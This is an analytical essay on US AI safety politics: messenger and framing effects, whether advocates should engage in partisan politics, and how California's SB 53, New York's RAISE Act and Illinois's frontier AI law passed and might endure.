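### Why the messenger matters

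Brodeur and colleagues found that messages about AI and energy had almost the same effect whether they came from a scientist or a journalist. But the two versions of each text were nearly identical, and neither messenger had a name or a party. A messenger's known politics can matter much more, as happened when people read warnings that tied ChatGPT to the party they opposed.

An unexpected messenger can be especially persuasive because their support can be stronger evidence. Suppose a senator who supports nearly all regulation would call for AI safety tests 90% of the time if a model was dangerous and 60% of the time if it was not. Her call for tests would be 1.5 times as likely if the model was dangerous. A senator who opposes nearly all regulation might call for tests 30% of the time if the model was dangerous and 5% of the time if it was not, which makes his call six times as likely if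 the model was dangerous. By Bayes' rule, a voter who initially saw a 20% chance that the model was dangerous would raise that estimate to 27% after hearing the first senator, or to 60% after hearing the second.

Listeners also use the messenger to guess what policy will follow. When a conservative pastor says that children need protection from chatbots, a Republican parent may expect a law on age limits. If a progressive senator says the same thing, the parent may suspect that it will lead to a new federal agency. The pastor therefore has less to explain before the parent will consider the proposal.

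This is why results on wording alone, such as those from the anonymous quotations, may not hold during an election campaign. Some Democrats who agreed with Hawley's words would probably have disagreed if they had known who said them. A popular message can also lose its broad appeal if only one party's politicians repeat it.

### When a frame misleads

Choosing the reasons that matter most to an audience is ordinary persuasion. It becomes misleading when the speaker changes the facts, hides what the proposal would do or pretends to hold a belief.

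Miller's talk raises all of these questions except the second, since he was open about wanting a halt. He said the big AI companies want people to have their most intimate relationships with AI. Sotala replied that most of them seemed to discourage this, although he partly conceded the point when another reader mentioned Meta. Miller also spoke of "our faith". When a reader asked about his beliefs, he said he had considered himself an atheist for decades, was now agnostic, and did not oppose some of the genetic technologies his audience feared. He sincerely believes that superintelligence would be a disaster, but conservatives who thought he shared their religion had reason to feel misled.

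Trippenbach and colleagues recommend winning public support by talking about children and jobs, then using that support to secure safety tests, independent audits and liability laws that also reduce catastrophic risk. This is honest if campaigners believe in both reasons for these measures and say so. A parent who supports testing chatbots for their effects on children has not agreed to a pause on advanced AI, and may feel used if a campaign claims she has.

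The strategy also relies on vivid stories about suicides linked to chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues write that such stories lead people to think these deaths are more common than they may be, and count this as an advantage, but it risks misleading people about the danger. They also recognise that the strategy could fail if politicians respond with parental controls and do nothing more.

Recordings and posts spread widely, so people can now easily compare what a campaign tells different groups. A campaign can offer each group different reasons for its position and remain credible if it gives them all the same estimate of the danger and supports the same bill. But if it tells conservatives that the left runs AI companies and tells liberals that Trump controls them, each side could point out the contradiction, and neither would have much reason to trust the campaign's warnings about AI.

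### From survey answers to votes

All the framing effects above were measured soon after people read a message. Such effects often fade, and most of those from the conversations with politically unexpected chatbots did. A campaign might sustain an effect by repeating its message, though replies from opponents might weaken it.

People also agree more readily than they act. By the end of the British trial, over a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is a better measure than a stated intention, though signing takes only a minute. About 300 people joined a march in London in February 2026 that *One year of PauseAI UK* describes as the largest protest ever held solely about the risks of AI. Half of them came with Pull the Plug, a group that campaigns on AI's existing harms.

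Toscano and Stone tried to measure how a candidate's position on AI affects votes. They told each respondent about a Democratic or Republican candidate who held one of three positions: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state AI laws, or speeding up permits to generate power for data centres. Respondents said whether this made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Because the researchers assigned the party and the position at random, they could compare the positions fairly.

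Supporting liability for harm to children helped candidates among both Trump and Harris voters. Supporting limits on state laws hurt Republicans in the 17 states where Trump had done best, even among voters on their own side, but not in other states. This suggests the argument over preemption could matter most in Republican primaries. Toscano and Stone themselves advise taking people's predictions about their own votes "with a grain of salt".

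Even if predictions were accurate, the effect on votes would depend on how strongly each side feels. Suppose 80 of 100 voters support safety tests and 20 oppose them. If 4 of the supporters and 7 of the opponents would change their vote over the issue, a candidate who backs the tests loses a net three votes, even though most voters support the policy. Party loyalty can also keep the number of switchers very small, as it did among Republicans who opposed data centres.

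## Whether safety advocates should avoid partisan politics

AI safety advocates in the United States disagree about whether to work through the political parties. Some want to keep AI safety out of party conflict. Others would campaign only on AI, get laws passed quietly before most voters take an interest, or accept help from whichever party offers it. These strategies depend on different assumptions about how much attention AI will get, how popular safety rules are, and whose agreement advocates need.

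| Strategy | Salience of AI | Popularity of safety rules | Who holds power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out of party conflict | Advocates can keep AI from becoming a party issue | Broad, unless one party turns against them | Either party can block policy for years |
| Campaign only on AI | It will rise, because the demands are political | Opponents will try to reduce it by linking safety to the left | Republicans, whose support is essential |
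| Pass laws quietly | It will rise, but advocates can delay it | It will follow the public mood more than the evidence | Legislators and companies who could make a deal now |
| Accept partisan allies | It is already high and should go higher | They are already popular | Trump, above all |

### Keeping AI out of party conflict

The case for staying out of party conflict draws on *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*, by the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones. They observed that a policy area can stay stable for long periods while a small group of officials, committees and interest groups settles matters in technical language and adjusts the rules gradually. A disaster, a new description of the problem or a social movement can then push it into general politics, where parties fight over it and policy may change suddenly.

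Supporters of avoiding partisan politics cite gun control as a warning. American policymakers treated it mainly as crime prevention until 1977, when the National Rifle Association turned from hunting and marksmanship to defending the right to bear arms. The issue became part of people's political identity, and states moved in opposite directions. Some let people carry guns without a permit, while others let courts take guns from people judged dangerous. If AI safety went the same way, a party that opposed it on principle could undo the rules whenever it won power. A dangerous AI system might then appear before supporters of the rules could win another election.

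To prevent this, they suggest briefing members of both parties on the same evidence every year, giving journalists on the left and right early access to research, and having AI companies report incidents to a confidential shared database, as American aviation does. They cite the protection of the ozone layer as an encouraging precedent, where the evidence of damage was clear and the industry helped to work out a solution.

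Despite party conflict over guns, there is still wide support in both parties for keeping them from people under domestic violence restraining orders. Party conflict over AI might likewise leave a few measures that both sides accept. Whether those measures would be enough depends on how much regulation the danger requires. Someone who thinks incident reports and audits would be enough could accept AI becoming a partisan issue more easily than someone who thinks only a worldwide halt will work.

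A more serious objection is that quiet expert work can start the conflict. Safety advocates took technical proposals to the Biden administration because it was in office. Some now think that Biden turned many Republicans against the proposals simply by adopting a few of them. If so, advocates could have avoided the problem only by winning over Republicans at the same time or by turning down a government willing to help.

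It may also be too late to keep the parties from taking sides. In a database of every member of Congress, NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI* found nearly 70% of Republicans generally positive about AI and nearly 60% of Democrats generally critical. Fewer than 15% of either party took the opposite view. These figures measure attitudes to AI in general, and a Republican who welcomes the technology can still want companies to test it. But a member known as an ally of the AI industry has more to lose by supporting rules the industry dislikes.

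### Campaigning on AI and nothing else

*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* argues that AI safety is unavoidably political, since its supporters want governments to regulate some of the world's richest companies and sign treaties with rivals. It asks those supporters to stay out of all other political causes. If an astronomer believed that an asteroid had a 50% chance of hitting Earth in 2035 but kept posting about zoning reform between television appearances, people would start to wonder how real the asteroid was, even if she were right about zoning.

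The essay uses "load-bearing" for the politics a cause cannot do without, which for AI safety includes licensing, treaties and controls on computing power. It calls opinions on immigration, feminism or the Middle East "hobby politics". Each one loses the movement some credibility with people who disagree, which hurts everyone in the movement.

Safety organisations should take no position on other subjects. If they endorse candidates at all, they should do so only because of the candidates' positions on AI. The more public a person's role, the more they should keep their other causes to themselves. Advocates should also recruit champions on both the left and the right, because companies that dislike regulation will try to make the issue partisan however neutrally anyone describes it, as they did with climate change.

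One reader objected that advocates should have joined the left, which already distrusted the industry. Many safety-minded people had instead gone to work for AI companies and, in the reader's view, helped drive the race. The essay's author replied that much of the left thinks AI is a scam that doesn't work, which is a poor basis for an alliance with people who fear it may become too capable. The author also noted that Republicans would hold power until at least 2028. Democrats have since won Congress, but most bills still need Republican votes in the Senate and Trump's signature, so the author's conclusion still holds.

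The asteroid comparison is also weaker than it seems. Another reader pointed out that the programmer Richard Stallman comments on dozens of causes, and this had never cast doubt on his concern about the climate. People with strong opinions on other subjects can even be better messengers. Conservatives have reason to listen to Josh Hawley on AI because they know he agrees with them about much else, which they would have had to guess if he had spoken only about AI.

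The rule therefore suits research institutes, whose evidence both parties need to trust, better than it suits politicians. It is also hard to apply in borderline cases. Warnings about jobs and children seem to mobilise more Americans than warnings about extinction, but a safety group that campaigns on jobs has arguably taken up a second cause.

### Passing laws before most voters take an interest

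In *Seductive Salience*, Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, argues that advocates are wrong to assume that public attention will produce good policy. He expects that once AI is a major issue, people will blame it for any rise in unemployment, whatever the cause, and politicians will link it to the issues they already campaign on. Bernie Sanders has spent his career fighting corporations, so he became an advocate of a pause. The success of such campaigns will depend mostly on how voters feel about the economy and Sanders's politics, and only a little on the actual risks.

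Leicht thinks public attention makes both drastic laws and badly designed ones more likely. Suppose a quiet deal would certainly produce a modest rule worth 3 points on some scale of safety, while a public campaign has an even chance of producing a strong law worth 8 or a harmful one worth −4. The campaign is worth only 2 on average, so most people should prefer the deal. But someone who believes anything below 5 ends in catastrophe should choose the campaign, because only the campaign could prevent it. Leicht accepts that people who think the odds of doom are unbearably high will reason this way. Much of his disagreement with them is therefore about how dangerous AI is, which political skill cannot settle.

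He does not recommend silence on every issue. Redistribution after large job losses would need public pressure, so he suggests preparing workable proposals before politicians turn to worse ones. He considers a tax on tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, one of the worse options and prefers a higher corporate income tax. Mallory McMorrow, a candidate in a Democratic Senate primary, proposed a token tax to pay for apprenticeships, according to The New Republic's *The TNR Blue Book*.

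Leicht thinks that safety rules for the most capable models and treaties between governments need more precision, so advocates should avoid drawing public attention to them while seeking a compromise with the companies. Both sides could even use their political money to persuade candidates to talk about other issues. Companies have a reason to compromise, because if they block every modest rule, advocates will turn to populists who are willing to do the industry more damage.

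Other supporters of this approach expect AI to become partisan by 2028 whatever advocates do, because they think every prominent issue does in a two-party system. They want to use what remains of "Secret Congress", a nickname for bipartisan lawmaking on subjects too obscure for the parties to fight over. Their main example was the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan deal that has come under strain since Democrats won the House.

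In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht predicted a short period for making policy after the midterms, followed by chaos when the presidential primaries begin. If he is right, Congress is in that period now. *How new issues become polarized* reports that state legislators introduced nearly 150 AI bills between 2019 and 2022, before AI was a prominent issue, and that some won strong support from both parties. But legislators can easily ignore a bill that few people have heard of, so a lack of attention does not guarantee progress.

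The strategy also raises a democratic objection, which Leicht says keeps him up at night. He answers that elected representatives are entitled to attempt a solution and let voters judge the result. That is a reasonable defence of ordinary committee work, but a poor one of spending money to keep candidates from raising a subject, because voters cannot choose between candidates on an issue neither mentions.

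### Accepting partisan allies

In *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) agrees that it would be bad if the right became more hostile to AI safety, but he doubts that support from Democrats would cause this. He argues that taking up a popular position makes a politician look better without making the position look worse.

He gives several examples. Trump retreated on tariffs and on the federal immigration operation in Minneapolis after intense criticism from Democrats, because both policies were unpopular. Biden's handling of the southern border was also unpopular, and Republican attacks did not make him want a looser border. When Sanders came out against Flock cameras, which record passing cars' number plates, many people on the right said online that they disliked him but agreed with him.

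Lovely thinks Trump may be the only person who could bring about a pause on his own, and that he will act only if the issue becomes much more prominent. Many of the people with the biggest audiences are partisans, so advocates need them. Lovely would fund groups on the right as well as the left. He expects few groups to refuse money from a donor who also supports their opponents, unless the donor is as famous a partisan as George Soros or Charles Koch. The AI industry's largest super PAC already works this way, with one affiliate for each party.

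His argument depends on AI being a prominent issue, and other writers disagree about whether it is. *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* argues that Americans widely dislike AI but give it very little weight when they vote. *AI populism's warning shots* (2026), by contrast, describes its salience as rising faster than that of any other issue. Both can be true, because the share of voters who name an issue as their top concern can triple from 1% to 3% and still be small. The level of salience matters more to Lovely's argument than its growth, because Trump has little to fear from voters who dislike his position on AI but choose a candidate based on the cost of living.

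### Whether tariffs and the border resemble AI risk

Tariffs raise prices within months, and people in Minneapolis could film what federal agents were doing. In both cases, Trump could end the damage by stopping something his own government had started. Advocates of AI safety want him to start something new, and to accept downsides now to prevent a harm most people have never seen. If the policy works, the harm will not happen and he will have little to show for it.

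Another problem with the tariff example is that investors may have influenced Trump more than Democrats did. He suspended most of his new tariffs in April 2025, after a week in which share and bond prices had fallen sharply. Investors would push him against a pause on AI. Lovely himself says it will be exceedingly difficult to get Trump to do something he thinks will hurt the stock market.

The border is a closer match in one respect, because Biden had to impose restrictions rather than lift them. But voters could see crowded shelters and read monthly counts of crossings, while nobody can measure each month how close AI systems are to escaping control. The posts about Flock cameras show that some people on the right will agree with Sanders about surveillance, which many of them already distrusted. Those who disagreed may have said nothing, or said so elsewhere.

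Lovely's examples also leave out popular policies that failed. In 2013 about nine in ten Americans supported background checks on more gun sales, and President Obama campaigned hard for a bill to require them after a school shooting. The bill won 54 votes in the Senate but needed 60. Most Republican voters agreed with Obama, but the minority who opposed the bill cared more about it, so Republican senators had more reason to fear them.

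A proposal's popularity can also change. Republicans have grown less worried about AI since 2023, and Democratic warnings about climate change may have made some of them more sceptical of it. Lovely is probably right that one endorsement from Sanders does little harm to a proposal most Republicans already like. He has less evidence about what happens after Democrats spend several years warning about AI while a Republican president calls the danger a hoax.

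### How three state laws passed

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the most capable AI models. Republican support differed greatly between California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315.

Before California enacted SB 53, Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and then asked a group of experts to propose a framework, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Senator Scott Wiener, also a Democrat, wrote both bills. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) lists two sponsors for SB 53, both Democrats.

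The tracking service BillTrack50 lists 91 sponsors for Illinois's law, led by two Democrats but including Republicans. The television station WAND and the Daily Herald newspaper reported the Illinois votes.

| Vote | For | Against | Republicans in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Senate, May 2025 | 37 | 0 | At least 7 of 10 |
| California Assembly, September 2025 | 59 | 7 | 4 of 20 |
| California Senate, September 2025 | 29 | 8 | Probably 2 at most |
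| Illinois Senate, May 2026 | 52 | 5 | At least 12 of 19 |
| Illinois House, May 2026 | 110 | 0 | At least 32 of 40 |

The "at least" figures assume that every Democrat voted in favour, so the true numbers may be higher. The Assembly figure comes from the names in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2025). The journal does not list members' parties, but 20 members, the same number as the Republican group, voted together against a transport bill the same day. Four of them supported SB 53, seven opposed it and nine did not vote. In California a bill needs a majority of all members, so not voting has the same effect as voting no but attracts less notice.

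California's first vote on SB 53 was unanimous because the bill then required much less. In May 2025 it protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing centre. In July Wiener added duties to publish safety plans and report incidents. By September the bill had lost most of its Republican support, and it passed with the votes of Democrats and a handful of Republicans. Newsom signed it on 29 September and presented it as a way to "boost innovation and protect public safety", according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025).

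New York's RAISE Act, written by the Democrat Alex Bores, passed the legislature in June 2025 with votes from both parties. That vote is limited evidence of bipartisan support for the final law, because New York's governor can negotiate changes to a bill before signing it, as MultiState's *New York’s AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* explained while the bill awaited her decision. Governor Kathy Hochul did so, and the version she agreed to was closer to California's than the one legislators had approved.

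Illinois's law had by far the clearest support from both parties, although it is in one way the strictest. Illinois was the first state to require outside audits of large developers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). The law also makes them report safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

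Support from OpenAI and Anthropic helped the bill by leaving Republicans who listen to business little reason to object. Schweikert (2026), in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*, reported that industry lobbyists had urged legislators to follow New York and California, creating a de facto national standard. It also helped that the sponsors responded to criticism. After the Republican leader in the Senate complained that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor, amendments the following week set out who could do the job, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. A technology trade group still objected.

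The Illinois bill is good evidence for Leicht's strategy. AI was already a prominent issue in May 2026, but the bill was not, and legislators and companies settled its details without much public argument. However, the companies wanted Illinois to copy California because California already had a law, and that law had passed with few Republican votes. So one party acting alone can set terms that both parties later accept.

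Republicans were in the minority in all three states and could not have stopped these bills, so they lost little by voting for them. Utah, which Republicans control, is a harder test. A Republican's bill failed there after the White House opposed it. No Democratic campaign had made that bill partisan, and avoiding hobby politics would not have saved it.

### Keeping a law after power changes hands

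Biden's executive order on AI lasted less than 15 months, because a new president can cancel an order with a signature. Laws are harder to repeal. Congress passed the Affordable Care Act, which extended health insurance, in 2010 without any Republican votes. In 2017, Republicans controlled the presidency and both chambers, but their attempt to repeal it failed by one vote in the Senate.

By then millions of people had insurance they were afraid of losing. A rule that makes AI companies publish safety plans has no such group to defend it, since nobody can point to a disaster it spared them. Its best defenders may be the companies, because a developer that has already paid for audits and written its plans gains little from repeal and may want competitors to bear the same costs.

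A law is more likely to last if both parties vote for it, because legislators who supported it will look inconsistent if they later attack it, but bipartisan support doesn't guarantee that it will survive. In 2001, large majorities of both parties passed the No Child Left Behind Act on school standards. Both parties came to dislike it, and Congress replaced it in 2015.

How long a law lasts may also depend on which party it comes from. Democrats generally favour regulating business, so a Democratic government might well keep AI rules that Republicans had written. Republicans have already cancelled rules they associated with Democrats. If this is right, advocates who care about durability should value a Republican sponsor more than another Democratic one, even when they don't need the sponsor's vote.

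The main threat to the three state laws is federal, since Democrats are unlikely to lose all three legislatures soon. Congress could preempt them, and the Trump administration is already challenging state AI rules. IAPP's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* describes one stalled attempt in Congress, a package by the Tennessee Republican Marsha Blackburn that would limit state bills. Blackburn was also running for governor, and IAPP noted that as governor she might promote the kind of state bills she was trying to restrain. State officials in both parties have a reason to protect their own powers, so the laws have some allies whose motives are unrelated to AI.

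Officials can also stop enforcing a law that has not been repealed. Illinois does not let individuals sue under its law, so enforcement depends on whether the state pursues companies that break it. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a later governor or attorney general who thought it a mistake could bring no cases.
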